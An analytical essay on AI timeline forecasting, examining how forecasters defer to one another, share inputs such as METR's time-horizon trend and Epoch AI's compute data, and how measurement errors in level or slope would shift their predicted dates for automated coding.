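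Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts anti-herd, meaning that their earnings forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Many later applications of their test also found anti-herding. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found it in forecasts of housing construction, and in Canada and the United States stronger anti-herding was associated with lower accuracy. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine currencies from 1995 to 2024. The Bernhardt test more often indicated anti-herding, but another test, based on how forecasters revise, suggested herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus and in only 44% when they used an earlier one. News that reaches everyone in the same month could explain much of that gap, since it moves each forecast and the consensus together.

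Studies disagree about whether forecasters herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* reports that analysts herd when they recommend stocks. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* used mergers between brokerages, which change the number of analysts following a company, and found strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd in their earnings forecasts. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found anti-herding in most industrial economies but herding in a set of emerging ones, and more herding when forecasts were very uncertain. That last result is the most worrying for AI, where uncertainty is always high, although economists in a crisis face different pressures from people who write about AI on their own websites.

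Forecasters can produce a value of one half without being independent, because the test detects only forecasts that depart from a person's best estimate in a direction related to the consensus. People who extend the same faulty series pass the test, and so do people who give a colleague's forecast the weight that the colleague's record deserves. The high correlation between economists' errors in forecasting US growth is therefore not by itself a sign of herding.

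### Deference among AI forecasters

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the suspicion that most people who talked about AI timelines had not worked them out for themselves. If people treated each other's timelines as independent, a whole community could grow confident based on perhaps ten people's thinking. The post asked readers to name the people they were deferring to and invited them to fill in a survey.

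In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong answered the survey, listing the three sources they deferred to most. They named Ajeya Cotra and themselves most often, each at least twice as often as any other source. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. The organisers thought some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions, and grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together in a second plot of the results.

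The survey gives only a rough picture of that community. The respondents volunteered, and people with their own views may have been keener to take part or to say they relied on themselves. The organisers did not ask how much weight each person gave to each source, and respondents had to decide how much thought made a borrowed view their own. The results also describe readers of two forums four years ago, most of whom probably never published a forecast.

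Some of the people they named defer as well. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on AI timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, because they have far more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. Kokotajlo described a smaller case in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He chose a five-month doubling time for coding uplift, rather than the 3.6 months implied by the Anthropic surveys, partly because Eli Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, felt that the true figure was longer. That choice delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by about six months. His estimate of present uplift also took account of Greenblatt's private estimate. Someone who relied on Cotra and someone who relied on Kokotajlo could therefore both have relied partly on Greenblatt without knowing it.

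At least one forecaster tries to avoid what they called deference cascades by usually reporting their view before deferring to anyone. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, they gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years, and said this was close to that view. Taking other people's opinions into account would make their distribution a little wider and their median somewhat later. They acknowledged that the two views are hard to separate, because they formed their own while talking to many other people.

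These cases show deference rather than herding. Kokotajlo treated his colleagues' judgment as evidence about a quantity that is hard to measure, and he explained why. Nothing suggests that he did so to avoid standing alone. In the same update, his median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, while those of his co-authors Brendan Halstead and Lifland were January 2029 and January 2030. Gaps that wide would be surprising if they were afraid to disagree. Herding could still exist among AI forecasters, and the Bernhardt test cannot yet rule it out for long-range dates because it requires outcomes and most of the milestones lie in the future.

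Readers can correct for deference if the forecaster discloses it. Kokotajlo published both doubling times, so anyone who already counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions separately can go back to the shorter one. A forecaster who herds, however, has a reason to hide the figure they would otherwise have given, and asking for their sources would not reveal it. Anonymous or simultaneous forecasts might, because they reduce the reward for staying with the crowd. Neither disclosure nor these ways of forecasting would correct an error in the shared evidence. If the Anthropic employees in the surveys increasingly overestimate how much AI helps them, everyone who extrapolates from their answers will expect the Automated Coder too soon, even if they work independently.

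## How far AI forecasts rest on the same inputs

AI forecasters publish enough about their methods that readers can trace many of their numbers to a source. Most of the prominent forecasts use METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's data or both, and several of the models are based on others in the group. The forecasters differ more in what they think a milestone requires and in how they expect growth to change.

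### Where the numbers come from

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of its best engineer's coding work faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two methods, both of which relied on METR's tasks. The first extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to the horizon Lifland and Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need. The second estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that is part of the collection behind METR's trend, and then added time for remaining difficulties such as large codebases and vague instructions. The largest addition, 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic, was the time AI would need to handle longer tasks, which they also estimated from METR's trend.

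The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model still starts from METR's chart, but it plots time horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of the date. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said the reason for the change was that a doubling that takes four months today could take longer later, because AI companies can't keep increasing their spending, chips and research staff at the present rate for long, or less time, because AI may speed up research. The model uses METR's series to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, and a separate projection to estimate the date.

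Kwa's February 2026 model doesn't use time horizons, so errors in METR's measurements don't enter it directly. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. According to Kwa's note for METR, the parameter values are basically educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around. His compute figures agree with Epoch AI's estimates at first and approximate the AI Futures Model's after 2030. His date is therefore not a fully independent check on the AI Futures Project's, because the two forecasts share some assumptions.

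Epoch AI mostly forecasts inputs. The first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and by extrapolating current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its GATE model uses the human brain to estimate the compute required for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gives a date of 2034 with its median settings. Other forecasters use Epoch AI's figures for compute, company revenue and the ECI, so it influences many forecasts besides its own.

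In her yearly predictions, Cotra uses these series as evidence and also predicts their future values. Her January 2026 forecasts covered METR's longest time horizon, the top ECI score and AI companies' revenue. Because she forecasts the measurements directly, she doesn't need to decide what time horizon a milestone requires.

Expert panels include people who may not extrapolate any of these series, but organisers often supply the key evidence in the question. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) to consider several hypothetical test results. For example, they estimated how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Answers to such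 questions reveal disagreements about the consequences of a result, but every participant has to take the result as given.

| Forecast | Main data | Growth rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | METR's time horizons | Horizon doubles every 4.5 months, perhaps faster later | 80% horizon of 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |
| Kwa, February 2026 | Compute estimates and other timelines models | Compute grows 2.6 times a year and software efficiency 5 times | AI can automate 99% of AI research tasks |
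| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | METR's time horizons and a projection of effective compute | Horizon doubles every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland) | 80% horizon of 1 year (Kokotajlo) |
| Epoch AI's count of large models | Its own database of AI models | Current trends in training compute | 10²⁶ operations, among others |
| Cotra, January 2026 | METR's time horizons, the ECI and revenue | Long-run trend, with some allowance for the recent one | None, because the date is fixed |

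The data on compute and time horizons are also connected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that exponential growth in compute has driven the growth in time horizons. In its model, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress both directly and by slowing work on algorithms. A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend and another who extends Epoch AI's compute trend would then both predict advances too early, although they share no data.

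### Whether *AI 2027* relied on METR's chart

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay that questions whether time horizons can predict transformative AI, calls METR's benchmark the main input to the *AI 2027* forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors replied that they had formed their views and almost finished the scenario before METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025.

Both accounts fit the history, because the scenario and the forecast published with it were separate work. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's first draft dates from early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo was already extrapolating trends then, but from other data. He thought that AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. Also, if trends continued, AI would reach the top score on every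 benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027.

Lifland said the team had found METR's chart the most useful thing to extrapolate. The forecast came after the scenario, and moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning and changed little in the story. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project responded to the charge that it relied too much on straight lines by calling a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

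The chart also moved the two men's dates. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI moved from the mid-2030s to around 2031 after he worked on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 to 2028, mostly for other reasons, though he said the chart had pushed it slightly later. The same evidence had helped bring an early and a late forecaster closer together, so their closer agreement was not independent confirmation.

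Kokotajlo's early view and METR's trend matched less closely than it first appeared, which weakens the support they arguably give each other because he chose 2027 without the chart. Two critics, Peter Johnson and one who writes as titotal, found errors in the forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing these and making other improvements moved the time-horizon method's median, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The original result had matched the scenario, which may be one reason nobody caught the errors before publication.

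In April 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that METR's trend had flaws but was still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

### Why people with the same data give different dates

If the shared data determined the forecasts, people who used one model would get the same date. In August 2026, three co-authors using the AI Futures Model gave these forecasts for the Automated Coder, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

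| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians span 26 months, their early dates only five months, and their late dates four decades. They differ partly because they trust the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo mostly accepted its output. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

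The 2025 forecast allows a cleaner comparison, because forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the same list of remaining difficulties as Lifland and Jurkovic. They expected AI to need 12.7 months of progress to handle long enough tasks, somewhat less than the other two did. They estimated 18.3 months for working without outside feedback, against 6 for Lifland and 3 for Jurkovic, and 11 months for complex codebases, against 3 for each of the others. Their median with this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch's estimate was close to the others for task length, which has a published trend, but much higher for these two difficulties, which everyone had to estimate mostly by judgment.

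Even large differences in judgment may have little effect on the date. Lifland's threshold in the time-horizon method was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet both got a median of 2027. They gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In their version, the time falls by 10% with every doubling. Starting at 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to

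4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. From 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. With a constant doubling time, AI would reach them after 45 and 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months, leaving a gap of only eight months. This calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

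Lifland argues that an AI better than humans at every task would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must become superexponential at some point. He told AXRP that he now gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, up from 45% in the original forecast. As forecasters put more weight on this kind of growth, their disagreements about the threshold matter less and their shared estimate of the current growth rate matters more. They can still disagree widely about how strong the acceleration will be. Lifland estimated its strength mainly from his intuition about how much harder each length of task is than the last, with some weight on fitting past data, and other people's intuitions could easily differ.

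Forecasters who predict very different dates can also revise them together. Between January and April 2026, METR's new data led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Their medians for the Automated Coder both moved earlier and remained about two years apart, so an error in the new data would have skewed both forecasts in the same direction.

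People outside the AI Futures Project also respond to METR's findings. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel were among those who had announced new forecasts in the preceding days, though many others remained sceptical.

A forecast can use METR's unit of measurement without using its trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It still puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%. This forecast depends less on a single trend line because it treats progress on easily checked tasks as a poor guide to progress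 on other tasks.

### The three methods of August 2026

The agreement in August between time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave the AI Futures Project a stronger reason to trust its dates, and the group called it a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters before seeing what dates they would produce. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors might have subconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simpler uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

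All three methods depend on the same projection of effective compute, which the model can also express in ECI points. The ECI stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year. For time horizon, a forecaster extends the curve to the required horizon and reads off the effective compute at that point. For revenue, the group found that the leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and each author guessed what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. For uplift, the forecaster enters the current speed-up and its doubling time, and the model calculates the required ability from its account of how AI takes over coding tasks.

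Suppose the three methods imply that AI needs another 24, 27 and 30 ECI points. At 15 points a year, the dates are 19, 22 and 24 months away. If a shortage of chips cuts progress to 10 points a year, they become 29, 32 and 36 months. If AI speeds up research and progress rises to 20 points a year, they become 14, 16 and 18 months. The methods give similar dates at each rate of progress, but at most one of the three rates can be right.

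An error in the estimate of the ECI's present growth rate need not change the forecast date. If uplift doubles every five months and the ECI rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to a gain of about 6 points. If the ECI is actually rising by 20 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 8 points, but AI also gains those points faster, so the date stays the same. Errors arise when modellers project a rate that departs too much or too little from the present one, or when they use inconsistent rates.

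The AI Futures Project corrected an inconsistency of this kind in August. The model had matched current trends to the growth in effective compute that humans would have achieved without AI, but then projected growth with AI's help, so its forecast date for the Automated Coder was too early. Adding more methods that used the same conversion would not have exposed the mistake. Halstead also noted that the model's input series were rough and that nobody had updated them since December, which affects every method.

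The same people also choose the thresholds. Revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so at the present rate a forecaster who sets the required revenue ten times too low will predict the Automated Coder a year too early. Someone who expects AI to need little more ability to replace programmers may choose a low threshold in all three methods. Choosing thresholds without looking at the results helps prevent forecasters from deliberately matching them, but it can't remove optimism that affects every guess a person makes.

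As a further check, Kokotajlo noted that events had been moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace were 60%. The check draws on many kinds of events, but it assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario, so it reflects many of the same beliefs as their model.

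### When agreement between methods is evidence

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for comparing models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies, so a result might come from the simplification rather than from nature. If models with different simplifications give the same result, that explanation becomes less likely.

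The philosopher William Wimsatt examined what happens when models that agree are not independent in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). One of his cases was group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a whole group survive. Many mathematical models implied that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found large effects in experiments with flour beetles, and traced the conflict to simplifying assumptions, shared by the models, that made group selection look weak. Biologists had taken the models' agreement as evidence about evolution, when much of that agreement came from the shared assumptions.

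Agreement between methods is therefore evidence against an error only if that error would probably have made the methods disagree. For the three methods of August 2026, this is true of only some possible errors.

| Possible error | Likely effect on the three dates |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks are much easier to automate than real coding work | Only the time-horizon date is too early |
| Anthropic's staff increasingly overestimate how much AI helps them | Only the uplift date is too early |
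| Revenue is growing for reasons other than greater ability | Only the revenue date is too early |
| Growth in compute slows more than the model projects | All three dates are too early |
| AI speeds up AI research more than the model projects | All three dates are too late |
| The forecaster sets every threshold too low | All three dates are too early |

The agreement is some evidence, because METR's tasks, staff surveys and company accounts have different flaws, which would have to be similar in size and direction to produce similar dates by chance. Kokotajlo had good reason to become slightly more confident about how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, but much less reason to become more confident about when AI would reach that amount. Lifland and colleagues reported that, by November, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor to which even Kokotajlo's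 version of the model had given a probability below 4%. The projection behind all three dates had missed this speedup.

### Models with common ancestors

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they combine projections from dozens of models. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared the temperature and rainfall that different models simulate and arranged the models in a family tree. Most were closely related to their own earlier versions, and some had ideas or code in common with models from other institutions. Counting each model as independent gives extra weight to the largest family.

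In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz and colleagues (2019) reviewed ways of dealing with dependence between climate models. Models can have similar biases even if they share no code, because research groups read the same literature and test their models against the same observations. How much this matters depends on the question, since two models might treat clouds the same way but oceans quite differently.

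AI forecasting models build on a small number of earlier models. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, used effective compute to account for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept that approach and added the effect of AI automating research, which gave 2040. Epoch AI's GATE takes much the same approach. The AI Futures Project took many of its modelling choices from Davidson but replaced the brain comparison with benchmark trends, and Kwa then simplified that model.

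These models share a structure but have given medians as far apart as 2050 and the early 2030s. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes the newer data. The models' forecasts moved closer together partly because users entered the same recent history, so an unusual few years would skew all of them.

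Comparing closely related models can still show which assumptions a forecast depends on. Kwa removed superexponential growth in time horizons, the possibility of complete automation and any separate treatment of research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments), and still got a median of 2032 for 99% automation. This is good evidence that a date in the early 2030s does not depend on those assumptions. In his note for METR, he went further and wrote that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He based this on variations of the AI Futures Model. By his own account, the main uncertainties are how to measure progress in algorithms and how effective compute translates into automation, and all his variations needed assumptions about both.

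Methods from outside the family can test more of these assumptions. One is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue without estimating effective compute. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, starting from revenue of about $20 billion and multiplying by 4.1 each year. On that trend, revenue reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The date is close to Kwa's, but the method assumes that revenue can keep growing this fast for six more years, and it isn't clear what revenue would mark the arrival of AGI.

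AI academics surveyed in 2023, before METR's chart existed, gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. These dates are much later than those of the forecasters who now use the chart. The AI Futures Project gives such surveys little weight because the answers changed greatly with the wording of the questions and most respondents did not seem to have thought much about AGI forecasting. Both objections are fair, but setting the surveys aside also removes some of the most independent forecasts.

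Some older forecasts agree with the recent ones. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by estimating when computers would match the processing power of the brain. They could not have used METR's data, but they did assume computing power would keep growing. In 1988, Hans Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Anyone who counts Kurzweil and Legg as independent support for today's forecasts should also count Moravec's two dates.

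## Errors in the measurement that every user of a trend inherits

A flaw in METR's measurements affects nearly all prominent AI forecasts. How much it shifts their predicted dates depends largely on whether it stays the same size or grows over time.

### Level errors and slope errors

A series has a level error if every value is too high or too low by the same factor. It has a slope error if that factor grows, so that the series rises too quickly or too slowly. A level error changes only the starting point of an extrapolation. If the measured horizon is k times the true one, the forecaster leaves out log₂(k) doublings, and

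error in the date = doubling time × log₂(k)

A tenfold overstatement in the measurement equals 3.3 doublings. With a four-month doubling time, it makes a forecast about 13 months too early, whether the milestone is near or far. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling, so beyond about 13 doublings, a one-month error shifts the forecast by more than the tenfold overstatement does.

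METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the time-horizon paper, argued that steep growth makes forecast dates fairly robust to large measurement errors. This holds for errors that shift every horizon by the same factor, and more so now that the trend has steepened. At the seven-month doubling time METR reported then, a tenfold error of this kind moved the forecast date by 23 months. But METR was confident only that the slope was between one and four doublings a year. Growing from a one-hour horizon to a 40-hour work week takes 5.3 doublings, or 16 months at the fastest rate in that range and 64 months at the slowest.

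An error that affects only the longest tasks distorts a forecast more than an equal error across all tasks, because it changes the slope of the trend. Suppose the chart shows the horizon rising from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every four months. The short tasks are accurate, but METR has overestimated the human times of the longest ones by a factor of two, so the latest horizon is really 8 hours and the true doubling time is 5.3 months. A forecaster who trusts the chart expects a 2,000-hour horizon in 28 months, but the corrected trend reaches it in 42. If every value on the chart were instead double its true value, the doubling time would still be four months, and the corrected trend would reach 2,000 hours in 32 months.

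One of the 2025 paper's main authors responded to this worry in a note for METR, arguing that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that varies with length would have little effect on the doubling time. The arithmetic supports this for the long-run trend, since a factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings and losing one lengthens the doubling time by only 8%. But forecasters now mostly use recent trends with doubling times of three to four months, which METR fits to one or two years of models and far fewer doublings. The note also cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

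### Weak points in the data

Time Horizon 1.1 uses expert estimates instead of measured human times for 29% of its tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models. In a discussion under *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same data, a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The statistician also recalled hearing that, for some tasks where METR had both, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

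The tasks also became too easy. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence for an upper limit. METR's error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes and the upper limit was over 20 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

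With so few hard tasks left, choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an unintended penalty term in the fitting procedure, which METR removed in March 2026. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it changed the trend's slope as well as its level. The effect was small. If the last horizon in a two-year run of six doublings falls by 20%, the doubling time goes from 4 months to 4.2. Still, everyone who extended the chart before March had the same error in their forecast.

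Small samples also make the measurement easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the earlier collection had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its models' measured horizons by training them on such contests, even if the models improved little at other work.

A broader problem is that AI companies can use any automatically graded task, including the kind METR uses, for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its scores, and they train heavily on such tasks. The METR note concedes that it is hard to build gradable tasks without overstating real-world performance at least somewhat. If this training gives models a constant advantage on graded tasks, anyone who uses the trend to forecast ordinary work will get the level wrong. If companies do more of it each year, the advantage grows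 and the slope is wrong too. Other benchmarks have much the same bias, so a forecaster who checks METR's trend against the ECI could easily miss it.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. When METR applied its method elsewhere, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. At a four-month doubling time, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter means a lag of 21 to 27 months, provided the trend in that field is just as steep. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to a collection of mathematical problems and concluded that horizons depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts, and are not fixed properties of a model.

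The choice of human baseline can change horizons enormously but projected dates only modestly. One participant in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* had proposed comparing models with humans at each task length instead of using a fixed success rate. They accepted that the resulting horizons were very sensitive to the human data, but a stronger human baseline moved their projected date for human-level performance only from early to late 2026. They also thought that METR's fixed success rates probably understate the pace of progress, which would make the trend's slope too shallow, the opposite of the error critics usually suspect.

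### What changed in November 2026

The update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, which eased the shortage of hard ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had found a similar pace with the previous collection of tasks, which is some reassurance about the slope. But Newsroom America describes the times people need for the added tasks as estimates, so the update does not settle how accurate the scale is for the longest tasks.

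On tasks that call for judgment, models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If automating AI research depends on such choices, a forecast based on a perfectly accurate time horizon for checkable tasks could still get the date of automation wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of rapid AI timelines, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

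### What independent reanalyses found

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the successes and failures of 26 AI models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

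Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a METR-style fit by all twelve measures they tried. It corrected the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted the models' abilities directly, on a suitable scale, the points almost coincided with METR's. METR's line may therefore be a better record of ability than of time horizon.

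That distinction matters more for the future than for the past. The available tasks run to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the nearly straight relationship to continue beyond them. If difficulty rises more steeply for tasks that take between a week and a year, the time horizon will grow more slowly even if ability keeps improving at the same rate. If difficulty levels off again, the horizon will jump. Forecasters who extend a straight line to a horizon of a year all assume that neither will happen.

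ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times instead. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the tasks that nobody completed, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

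Even though the doubling time is stable, the remaining error in the slope still matters. At a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the time horizon shifts a forecast by just under five months. A 10% error in the doubling time causes the same shift over twelve doublings, which is about the distance from a 30-minute horizon to one working year. ErnestScribbler also identified a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster, the recorded lengths of long tasks would be too short, and AI would be progressing faster than the chart indicates.

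Even perfect measurements would not determine which curve to extend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project.

| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
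|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which here accelerates | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the further one. A commenter from METR replied that measurements going back to 2019 would probably favour an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law. The post's author then added the older models, found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, and questioned whether models that old should count in a forecast. Forecasters who all choose the same curve can therefore share a large error that no check against past data would reveal.

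The same post argued that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The post says this affects timelines by no more than about a year because it only shifts the level of the trend. That is roughly true of its accelerating curves, but the dates from its exponential curves move by 20 months.

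METR's side disputed both the size and the direction of the error. The commenter explained that METR's curve already includes all the tasks of a given length, hard and easy, and the author withdrew the claim that METR considers only typical ones. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published figures. The statistician suspected that the post treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. One reanalysis puts the 80% horizon at a tenth of METR's figure, and the other puts it at about double. If the horizon doubles every four months, that twentyfold difference equals about 17 months of growth.

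### Company data and the 80% horizon

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares the trend with records of how AI performs inside two companies, drawn from a November report by OpenAI on its research agents and Google's published documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimated an 80% time horizon for each company's models by converting ECI scores into METR's units. His estimates were 33 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one implied by Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gave ratios of 111 and 114.

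For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reliably complete only tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only tasks that take about 9. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

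The dispute is primarily about what the horizon measures. Company researchers give agents whatever work their projects need, which is often messier than METR's tasks. A model can have a horizon of hours on METR's tasks and minutes on company work, just as it can be good at coding and bad at operating a computer by sight. Naam blames the same preference for mechanically graded tasks that METR acknowledges, so the two sides agree on much of the explanation but differ over what a forecaster may conclude from the chart.

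If the ratio between an agent's benchmark horizon and its horizon on real research stays constant, the gap acts as a level error. Suppose an agent has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real research and a benchmark estimate 33 times as long, and both double every four months. The benchmark estimate reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 33 months, and the real horizon reaches it 20 months later. If the real horizon doubles only every eight months, it takes almost nine years to reach 2,000 hours. Naam's claim that the gap is growing therefore matters far more to forecasts than the current ratios do.

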